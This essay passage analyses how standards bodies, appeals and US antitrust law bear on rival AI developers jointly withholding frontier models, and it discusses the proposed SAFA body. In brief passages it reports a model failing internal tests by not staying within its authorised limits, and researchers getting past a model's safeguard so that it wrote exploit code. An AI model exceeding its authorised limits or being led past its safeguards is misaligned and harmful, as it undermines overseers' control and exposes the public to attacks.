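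Hydrolevel sued under antitrust law, and the Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three. ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Court replied that Hardin and James had acted with ASME's apparent authority, meaning that outsiders reasonably took them to speak for the society. It added that ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuse and would try harder to do so if it were liable.

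The case exposed a gap in the protection that a balanced vote provides. The rule on fuel cutoffs was adopted through the full process, but a few people were able to change how customers understood it. Today ANSI allows only the responsible standards body to issue official interpretations of an American National Standard. Every accredited body must have an interpretations policy, but ANSI's rules do not say who within the body must approve an interpretation. The right of appeal applies to developing, revising, reaffirming or withdrawing a standard, so a company harmed by an interpretation might not get a hearing.

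Interpretation would be even more important for frontier AI. If a group of AI developers agreed to withhold models with a certain dangerous capability, someone would still have to decide whether each new model had it. An employee of one developer who made that decision alone could keep a rival's model off the market, much as Hardin's letter kept customers away from Hydrolevel's product.

### The energy code appeals

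The International Code Council, which publishes model building codes, gave opponents of two energy codes more than Sulner got from ANSI. Its energy code is the basis for many state and local rules on new buildings. In late 2019, government officials voted online on proposals for the 2021 edition. They approved requirements to prepare new buildings for electric car charging and to wire new homes so that owners could later replace gas appliances with electric ones.

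Industry groups, including home builders and gas utilities, appealed. The council rejected complaints about how it had run the vote, but it agreed that these requirements went beyond the code's scope. It removed them in 2020, so the published code omitted provisions that the officials had validly voted for.

The council then gave committees the final vote on the energy code. For the 2024 edition, the committees approved similar requirements and industry groups appealed again. The panel that heard these appeals advised the council's board to reject them. In March 2024 the board instead moved the disputed requirements from the main code into appendices, which have no effect unless a state or city adopts them.

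The appellants had a reasonable legal argument. A standards body should keep to the scope it has announced, because people use that scope to decide whether to participate. US federal law also limits how states and cities can regulate the energy use of appliances, and a 2023 court decision against a gas ban in Berkeley, California, had made that limit more important.

However, an objection to scope is best made before the vote, when the voters can answer it. The council allowed it afterwards, which gave the losing side a second chance before a different and much smaller group. Anyone with standing could have used the procedure, but a trade association with its own lawyers can do so far more easily than a small city's building department. The 2024 decision is harder to defend than the earlier one because the board overruled both the committees that had debated the requirements and the panel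 that had heard the appeals.

These cases also show the risk of letting an appeals body change the text. ANSI's panel could not give Sulner his training option, however good his technical arguments were. The code council's board could change the result, and the industry groups used that power to undo a vote they had lost.

### The browser copy-protection appeal

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, asked its entire membership to decide an appeal in 2017. The appeal was about Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard that lets web pages play copy-protected video through a decryption component in the browser. Its supporters included browser makers and video companies. Tim Berners-Lee, the W3C's director, approved the standard in July.

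The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and W3C member, objected that the standard could expose security researchers to lawsuits. A 1998 US law restricts breaking copy protection, even to check whether software is safe. The foundation had asked the W3C to make its members promise not to use such laws against people doing legitimate work of this kind. Members would have kept their other legal rights, such as suing for copyright infringement. The W3C went ahead without requiring the promise.

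Under the W3C's rules, 5% of the members could force a vote on the director's decision. The foundation gathered enough support for the consortium's first such appeal. The members confirmed the decision by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions. The W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and the foundation resigned the same day.

A simple majority was enough to uphold the decision. Under the two-thirds test in ANSI's example, the standard would have failed by two votes. The appeal therefore confirmed majority support for the standard, but not the level of agreement that other standards bodies expect.

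Supporters of the standard argued that copy-protected video would exist with or without it, and that the alternative was a collection of separate plug-ins and apps with weaker security and privacy. This was a reason to publish the standard, but not a reason for companies to keep the power to sue researchers. Members could not settle that question in the ballot because they could only uphold or overturn the director's decision, not approve the standard on condition that companies promised not to sue researchers.

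This appeal came closer to reviewing the substance of the standard than an ANSI appeal would, because members could vote against a standard they thought harmful. But the same organisations that had taken part in the original process decided the appeal, and many of them had a commercial interest in the result. Independent researchers, who faced the legal risk, had no vote unless they belonged to a member organisation.

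## When courts and trade tribunals look at the procedure

After losing a dispute inside a standards body, companies can sometimes sue in national courts, and governments can sometimes bring cases to the World Trade Organization. Trade tribunals may refuse to recognise a standard because of who could join the body that wrote it. US antitrust courts give a standards body's procedure less weight, and they are the courts most likely to hear a challenge to a joint decision by rival AI developers.

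### Sardines and tuna at the WTO

The European Communities, now the EU, allowed only one species of preserved fish, found mainly in European waters, to be sold as "sardines". Peru exported a related Pacific fish. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations food standards body, had a standard that allowed the name for such fish if the label added, for example, the country or species. Peru argued that the Europeans had to base their rule on the Codex standard, since governments must use relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim.

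The Europeans replied that a standard could count only if it was adopted by consensus, and that Codex had not adopted this one that way. The WTO Appellate Body rejected this argument in *European Communities* (2002), usually called *EC–Sardines*. A note in the trade agreement says that international standards are based on consensus, but that the agreement also covers documents that are not. The drafters had also adapted their definition of a standard from an ISO/IEC guide but left out its consensus requirement, an omission the Appellate Body took to be deliberate. It added that standards bodies could still require consensus under their own rules.

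The six principles had little influence in that dispute. The panel that first heard it regarded the WTO decision of 2000 as a statement of preference that did not control the meaning of the treaty. Ten years later, the WTO Appellate Body gave the decision much more influence in *United States* (2012), known as *US–Tuna II*.

The United States did not allow a "dolphin-safe" label on tuna caught by setting nets around dolphins, a method that Mexican boats used. Mexico relied on a regional dolphin conservation agreement, which allowed the label if no dolphin died or was seriously injured in the catch. The Appellate Body held that this was not an international standard, because a country outside the listed groups could join the agreement only by invitation. Mexico called the invitation a formality, but the existing parties had to agree on each one by consensus, so any of them could block it.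 Mexico won on a different point, because the Appellate Body found that the US labelling rules discriminated against Mexican tuna.

The Appellate Body interpreted "open" using the 2000 decision, which it treated as a later agreement among WTO members about how to interpret the treaty. *Tuna* (2012), a legal commentary, notes that the ruling was generous in another respect, since an organisation can qualify even if it has written only one standard and mainly does other work. It links the closer scrutiny of openness to the legal power of international standards, which can be used against a government that ignores them. They also protect a government that follows them, because the treaty presumes that a rule in line with an international standard is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

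The two rulings differ mostly because the treaty's text defines an international body by its open membership but expressly covers documents that are not based on consensus. The tuna ruling did not make all six principles conditions, so a body that was open to every country but neglected coherence, for example, might still qualify.

A group of AI developers that admitted new members by invitation would probably fail the openness test, as the dolphin agreement did. A government that wrote the group's danger threshold into law could still defend its law, but without the presumption. The WTO agreement covers only goods, so it might not apply to a model that customers use over the internet, and no one could use it to bring a case against the developers themselves.

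### Why US agencies prefer open bodies

In the United States, procedure helps determine which private standards the government uses. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" instead of writing their own. An agency may decline to use a standard if using it would be unlawful or impractical, but it must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff.

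OMB's Circular A-119 defines voluntary consensus standards bodies by openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus. Its definition of consensus is close to ANSI's. Federal agencies are more likely to require a body's standard in their purchasing or write it into a regulation if the body has all five features.

Despite this preference, agencies can still use other private standards in some circumstances, and the circular gives outsiders no new right to sue an agency that ignores it. The circular applies to technical standards, so an agency that needed a test for dangerous hacking ability in AI models should look first for one from an open and balanced body. The agency would have no duty to adopt a group's decision that one company's model should stay off the market.

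### What the 2004 act protects

In US antitrust cases about agreements between competitors, the court's choice between two rules often decides the outcome. Some agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering whether they did any good. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, comparing the harm to competition with the benefits to competition.

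The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to apply the rule of reason when a qualifying standards body develops, revises or interprets a voluntary consensus standard, or uses one to check whether products conform. To qualify, the body's procedures must have the five features in Circular A-119. If the body also notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting the work, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. The act would reduce the risk that ASME faced in *Hydrolevel*, where it was held liable for what its volunteers wrote on its stationery.

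The act gives much less protection to the companies on the committee. It excludes participants from its definition of a standards body, and it leaves full liability in place for people outside the body's full-time staff whose businesses are likely to benefit directly from the standard. Under the act, the steel producer in *Allied Tube* would still have owed $11.4 million, three times the jury's award of $3.8 million. If Indian Head had instead sued the fire association and won the same award, the association could have limited its liability to $3.8 million by giving notice.

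A joint decision about a single product probably falls outside the act. The act takes its definition of a standard from Circular A-119, which refers to rules for "common and repeated use", and a decision to withhold a particular model applies only once. A body could come closer to meeting the definition by writing a general test for dangerous capabilities and applying it to each new model, because the act covers checks on whether a product conforms. But failing the test establishes only that the model did not conform. An agreement among developers not to sell models that fail is a separate agreement about sales. The act excludes agreements that divide markets or restrain prices, along with any exchange of sales or marketing information that the standard does not reasonably require.

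### When fair procedure has mattered in antitrust cases

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer who was not a member. It gave him no notice and refused to explain its reasons or hold a hearing. The Supreme Court said this collective refusal would have been illegal per se without the securities laws. Those laws gave the exchange a duty to regulate its members, which might have justified the order, but the exchange could not rely on that justification after denying Silver a chance to answer.

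In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a lack of procedure did not determine whether a group's expulsion of a member was illegal. Some lower courts had concluded that an unfair procedure could itself make a group's decision illegal. The case involved a buying cooperative of about 100 office supply shops that had expelled one of them without notice, explanation or a hearing. If an agreement is illegal per se, the Court wrote, "no amount of procedural protection would save it", and poor procedure does not make a lawful agreement unlawful per se.

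*Silver* was different because Congress had given the exchange a role in regulating the market. AI developers have no comparable statute, so they could not use a fair hearing to claim the protection the exchange sought. If Congress gave a joint body such a role, the body would need to offer notice and a hearing under *Silver*.

In *Northwest*, the Court reserved per se treatment mainly for refusals by groups with market power or control of something that rivals need to compete. The plaintiff had not shown that the cooperative had either. The leading AI developers and their cloud-computing partners might have both. If they denied computing power to a company that released a model against the group's advice, their position would be much closer to that of the exchange that cut Silver's lines.

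*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a more serious obstacle because it concerned safety. The society's ethics code forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that the rule of reason does not permit a defence based on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable", and added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

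### The letter on embedded SIM cards

The Justice Department gave procedure more weight in a 2019 letter to the GSMA, the trade association for mobile network operators. The GSMA writes the specification for embedded SIM cards, which let a phone's owner change networks without replacing a physical card. This helps customers but is less welcome to operators. The department concluded that the operators had used an unbalanced process that favoured them to adopt provisions that limited competition between networks.

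The GSMA proposed new procedures that gave phone makers and other companies a larger say, and planned to use them for a revised specification. The department then said it had no present intention of challenging the new procedures. Companies can ask for such a statement, called a business review letter, before they start a joint project.

The letter is probably the best evidence that a fairer process can satisfy an antitrust enforcer. But the department approved only a process for writing a specification, not the specifications the GSMA would write in future, and it kept the right to sue. Phone makers were also an obvious counterweight to the operators within the GSMA, because they gain when customers can switch easily. A group of AI developers would have to look outside its own industry for members with a reason to oppose unnecessary delay.

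### Rivals that agree to hold back a model

Under US law, the first question is whether AI developers acted separately. A developer may shelve its own model, and several may do so after reading the same alarming research, if each decides independently. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. Once developers agree to withhold models, they are limiting what customers can buy. The American law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that plaintiffs could describe coordinated slowdowns as agreements to restrict output or slow innovation. It adds that the statute on cooperative research gives only partial protection.

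The developers' most natural defence would be that competition pushes each of them to release too early, so each can wait only if the others promise to wait too. *Professional Engineers* makes this the hardest defence to use, because the engineers made almost the same argument about low bids and the Court said that such arguments belonged before Congress.

One reply is that an engineer's client can at least compare price with quality, but a model that helps someone attack a hospital harms patients who never chose to buy it. Competition for customers does not protect those patients. This is a good argument for a new law or regulation, but it is unlikely to persuade a court that must apply existing law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes an antitrust expert who cited the engineers' case to argue that agencies may not weigh safety benefits against harm to competition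 at all.

A better defence would rely on benefits to competition. A trusted test could help customers compare models or give hospitals enough confidence to buy one. Procedure would matter because the Court in *Allied Tube* tied the benefits of joint safety standards to an unbiased process. A written test, outside reviewers and a hearing for the affected developer would support the claim that the group acted on evidence and was not trying to stop a rival.

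| Arrangement | Probable treatment | What fair procedure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer applies a published test and decides alone | Lawful if the decisions are truly independent | Makes the test more credible |
| An open and balanced body writes the test and checks models against it | Rule of reason, with single damages for the body if it gives notice | A great deal, including access to the 2004 act |
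| Rivals promise not to release any model that fails the test | Uncertain, with a serious risk for the participants | Evidence that the test is objective |
| Rivals agree to hold back one model or choose its release date | High risk, possibly illegal per se | Very little |

The first two arrangements can be combined, with an outside body testing the model and the model's developer deciding whether to release it. This avoids most of the legal risk, but a developer under commercial pressure can ignore the test result. The promise in the third row would fix that problem, but it creates most of the legal risk.

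### What US authorities said and did in 2026

Companies had less official advice on these questions than in earlier years. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They asked for views on new guidance in February 2026, and ProMarket, a competition policy publication, notes that they specifically mentioned emerging technologies and data sharing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, responded by requesting guidance on AI safety. Comments closed in May and no replacement had appeared by July, according to the newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*.

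In April, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, was asked about reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. He would not discuss the case but said such cooperation was "certainly something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a limited antitrust defence for AI developers in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Developers who were sued would have to prove that they had cooperated in good faith and only to address a listed AI security risk. According to PolicyRisk's *S5105*, a summary of the bill, the attorney general could still ask a court to stop the cooperation, and price fixing and market allocation would remain illegal. Asianet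 Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the listed risks include loss of control over AI systems and cyber or biological threats. It also cited an unnamed source who said that the proposal had been included in the annual defence bill.

*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Senator Schiff's office, mentions joint work on threat assessments, testing and safeguards. An agreement to withhold a model might count as a safeguard, but it would also be an agreement about sales, and a court might not read a protection for security work broadly enough to cover it.

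On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for the leading developers to slow down and wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Three days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* adds that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

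Stanley Woodward, who by then headed the Justice Department's antitrust work, was more encouraging. On 17 September he said the government was considering updating its guidance on sharing cybersecurity information, and that any leading developer with a concern could have a meeting. None had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. OpenAI said it needed no waiver for the safety talks it was already holding with Anthropic and Google.

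These positions are compatible if the talks concern technical threats. The 2014 cybersecurity guidance covers technical information such as signs of an attack and defenses against it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that this guidance is a useful template for sharing an AI model's weaknesses, but does not settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. Decisions to withhold a model would therefore need new guidance, or at least a business review letter about a particular plan.

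On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development, largely through the public responses to Amodei's essay. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs did not object to any company slowing down alone. The complaint also cited a July statement by senior employees at several AI developers about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. That pressure is the main reason to coordinate, and the plaintiffs used the statement as evidence that coordination had begun. They may still struggle to prove an agreement, because executives can praise the same proposal on the same day without having promised each other anything.

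On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the dangers their technology may pose to consumers (AP, 2026, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*). Nothing in the confirmation suggests that the FTC is investigating cooperation between the companies. The agency had begun the investigation before Amodei's essay appeared. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that it also covers METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and that the FTC would demand information within weeks. The FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). A developer could therefore face a government inquiry for releasing unsafe products and a private lawsuit for agreeing with its rivals to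 slow down.

In November, most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption for joint safety work, but many wanted guidance or prompt business review letters. Developers would learn from either what the agencies plan to do, but neither would bind a court in a private case, so subscribers could still sue over a withholding agreement that the Justice Department had decided not to challenge. The Justice Department issued guidance on AI in December, but for a different purpose, to explain how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

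## How frontier AI models are withheld today, and the joint body now planned

AI developers have mostly withheld their models on their own, which avoids much of the antitrust risk of acting together. The US government has also intervened, most drastically in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to switch off two models that were already on sale. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a joint standards body for frontier AI, but little is public about how it would make decisions.

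### Decisions by a single developer

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's risk scale. OpenAI released the model but said only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, that model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

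OpenAI made both decisions under rules it had written, relying at least partly on its own tests. Apparently, no outside body could hear an appeal from a security company denied the full version of Astra, or from anyone who thought even the restricted version was too dangerous.

Anthropic has delayed a model at an earlier stage, pretraining, which is the longest and most expensive part of building one. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company wanted the model to meet a higher standard of security and alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)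 reports that smaller research projects are continuing during the delay and will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January.

This decision postpones creating a model rather than releasing one, but the procedure is similar. Anthropic set the standard, found that it had not met it, and will decide when it has done enough. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's. They could check whether Anthropic describes its safeguards accurately, but access does not give them a vote, and an evaluator who disagreed with the company would still need some way to act on that disagreement.

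There are reasonable arguments for leaving these decisions to the developer, which knows the model best, can act within hours, and loses sales if it is too cautious. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Amodei called even six weeks a substantial delay because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But that competition also gives a developer a reason to release too early, and other people bear most of the harm if it does. A right to contest a model's release would therefore protect the public more than a right to contest a decision to withhold it, though neither right formally exists at present.

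### The order that switched off Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, placed both under export controls, laws that Congress designed for physical goods. TechCentral reported that Anthropic had to disable the models worldwide overnight and restored them two weeks later.

The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the researchers simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code that could exploit them. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI #173* that officials then called Amodei, who explained why he saw no need to shut the model down. The officials complained that he was not taking the matter seriously. After the order, Anthropic's staff flew to Washington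 to meet them.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how to measure danger. Anthropic said that less capable models from its rivals could find the same flaws. If so, an attacker lost almost nothing when Fable 5 was switched off. The government could reply that the flaws in the demonstration were only an example, and that a safeguard that fails on an easy request may also fail on a hard one. Such a failure would matter more in a stronger model. Both arguments are testable, but there was no agreed test, and neither side had to answer the other's objection in writing.

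The order resembles the New York Stock Exchange's treatment of Harold Silver. The Exchange cut his telephone lines without notice or a hearing, whereas Anthropic got a call and a meeting. Anthropic said afterwards that the negotiation had followed no rules or protocol. Customers took no part, even those who lost a tool they were using. The government may sometimes be right to act first and hear objections later, because a model on sale can do harm while people argue about it. But the later hearing then needs a deadline and a standard of proof, and Anthropic seems to have had neither.

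Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that fears about cyberattacks led officials to intervene again that summer, over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It described both this intervention and the one over Fable 5 as improvised. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the export-control order had become "a standing policy tool" that the government could use against any developer it found inconvenient.

### What Hassabis proposed

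On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a plan for a more orderly process, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It calls on the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency.

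The new body would first choose benchmarks and set a threshold on each. A model that met certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not the public could download it. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Developers of frontier models would voluntarily share them with the body for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, signs of deception, and attempts to get around safety limits. It would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests that concerned national security. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass it before being sold in the United States.

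Hassabis's body would have at most 30 days to test a model, hear the developer's reply and reach a decision. ANSI gives outsiders at least that long just to comment on a draft. Faster decisions would suit a competitive industry, but they would leave little opportunity for anyone except the developer and the testers to take part.

Hassabis wants the body to update its tests frequently, perhaps every quarter, and eventually to write its own and keep them from the developers, who could otherwise train their models to pass. A standards body can publish a draft standard for saws for comment, but publishing these tests would reveal the questions. It could publish only the method and the pass mark, but outsiders would then have to trust that the questions measured what the body claimed. At first the body would write its tests in consultation with the developers, whose greater knowledge could give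 them much the same influence that the NSA had over NIST.

TechCentral described the board as majority-independent, with industry, government and open-source representatives alongside the technical experts. Hassabis wrote only that it would include independent experts and open-source representatives, which would allow a board of two such people and ten company executives. The difference matters because he expected industry to provide most of the money, since the body would need highly paid specialists and a great deal of computing power. Companies would then fund the organisation that decided whether they could sell their products, and an independent majority would be the main protection against their influence.

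Hassabis also wrote that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough. He did not say who would declare the situation serious enough, or how a developer could object. The slowdown is the part of the plan closest to a joint withholding decision, and it carries the greatest antitrust risk. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) presented the slowdown and the power to screen models as the plan's two main elements.

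The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all praised the proposal within a day. They had recently seen how quickly the government could take a model off the market, and a published protocol would be more predictable. Under the plan, the body would have tested Fable 5 before its launch, and Anthropic would have worked with it to fix any flaw found later. The government would have kept its export-control powers, as TechCentral noted, so an official who distrusted the body's verdict could still have overruled it.

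### From a federal plan to a private one

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

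The companies originally wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed a public-private regulator. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

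SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for how developers report safety incidents. It would also spell out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify independent auditors. The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some of this testing. Some members of the working group thought the Center had too few resources for increasingly complex models.

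Membership was also undecided. SAFA would decide which models count as frontier models and need evaluation. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Under ANSI's openness rule, they would have a strong claim to a vote from the start, because a threshold that SAFA sets in its first year could determine whether their next models need its approval.

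The three founders alone could not meet ANSI's limit for safety standards. With one vote each, they would need at least six voting members from other interest categories to bring their share down to one-third. If the founders were the only voters, any two could outvote the other under the two-thirds rule that ANSI gives as an example.

The people under discussion for senior posts included former White House officials from both parties and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included the researchers Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the Commerce Department's testing centre. The working group had not contacted everyone on the list, and some may no longer have been under consideration. Both researchers know the subject very well, but their positions show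 how hard it is to find experts without potential conflicts of interest, because SAFA might have to certify METR as an auditor and judge tests of OpenAI's models.

The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It had apparently not formally launched by early December. Its enforcement powers were unclear, so a developer that ignored its standards might face only bad publicity.

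### The White House commitment

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

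Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The companies also agreed to meet to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

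The accord is voluntary, legally unenforceable, and made up mainly of individual promises. The signatories agreed to ensure that problems get fixed, but not to withhold a model until then. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply while using different tests and reaching opposite conclusions about similar models. The agreement to meet and write common standards might solve this, which is roughly what SAFA's founders want it to do.

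In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers voluntary arrangements to regulation. Austin (2026) criticizes the arrangement in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, arguing that the promise of regular meetings looks like a soft antitrust waiver. She thinks the administration could tolerate cooperation it likes and threaten enforcement against cooperation that slows development. A company could hardly rely on such a waiver when deciding whether to join a rival in withholding a model.

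### The case for the joint body and the case against it

Supporters of a joint body can argue that it would improve on current practice, in which each developer chooses its own tests and the government has intervened without a published procedure. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complains that Congress can take several years to act on a technology that changes far faster. He proposed a federal agency, but the same complaint supports a private body that could start work immediately. Industry could also fund more testing than a small government office can afford. If companies start using common tests now, a later law could build on that experience.

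Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, attacked the idea on 13 September. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but accused the dominant companies of forming a "cartel" to write the rules for everyone else. His main precedent was from 1975, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose bond ratings counted for its capital rules. The commission never published criteria by which other firms could qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. Bond issuers paid the firms for their ratings, and the firms later gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages.

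The comparison is fairly close, since SAFA plans to certify auditors whom AI developers would probably pay. It is a stronger argument against a closed list of auditors than against certification itself. SAFA could publish its criteria and invite comments on each application, as ANSI does. But auditors would still depend on their clients. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

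Gomez also has a commercial interest, because Cohere competes with the companies he criticises and might have to meet standards they had written. That doesn't make him wrong, just as Motorola's interest in WiMAX didn't make its complaints about 802.20 wrong. He doesn't oppose all common rules, and Cohere seems to object mainly to who writes them. In November it joined OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security", whose signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

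Other critics make the related charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry ends up controlling the rules meant to restrain it. Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a complicated certification process that start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. An exemption for weaker models, as in Hassabis's plan, would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a small developer would face the full cost of compliance as soon as its model became good enough to compete.

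Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that a voluntary body would achieve much. He argued that comparable international bodies, including the committee that sets standards for banks, worked because countries and firms faced real consequences for ignoring them. He also warned that a process limited to the companies would give governments "cover to appear to be doing something". Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an older safety group that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded, similarly said of SAFA that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public concern by creating another organisation.

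The critics' complaints partly conflict. SAFA can hardly work as a cartel if it has no power, but giving it enough power to satisfy Wheeler would give Gomez more reason to worry. With more power, SAFA would therefore also need a wider group of voters and someone outside the industry to check their decisions. The Securities and Exchange Commission provides such a check on FINRA. Austin argues that self-regulation in the brokerage industry works only because of this oversight, and that SAFA has nothing equivalent.

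She also wants the public to have a say, and calls for governance that is representative, transparent and accountable. She cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if the standards slowed AI development. The poll does not show whether Americans would accept standards from a private body with some public members. Someone would also have to appoint representatives for the people a withholding decision protects, and the three companies would be poorly suited to do so.

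The same problem exists between countries. The South African publication TechCentral observed that Hassabis's plan gave African governments no say in a body that could decide which models reached their markets. A board of American companies, American officials and open-source developers would have difficulty meeting the WTO's openness principle.

### Proposals to give governments the final word

Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic agree that outsiders should test frontier models, but disagree about who should be able to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares a plan from OpenAI with the framework that Anthropic published eight days later. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release. Anthropic wanted a testing system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block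 or reverse the release of a model that failed.

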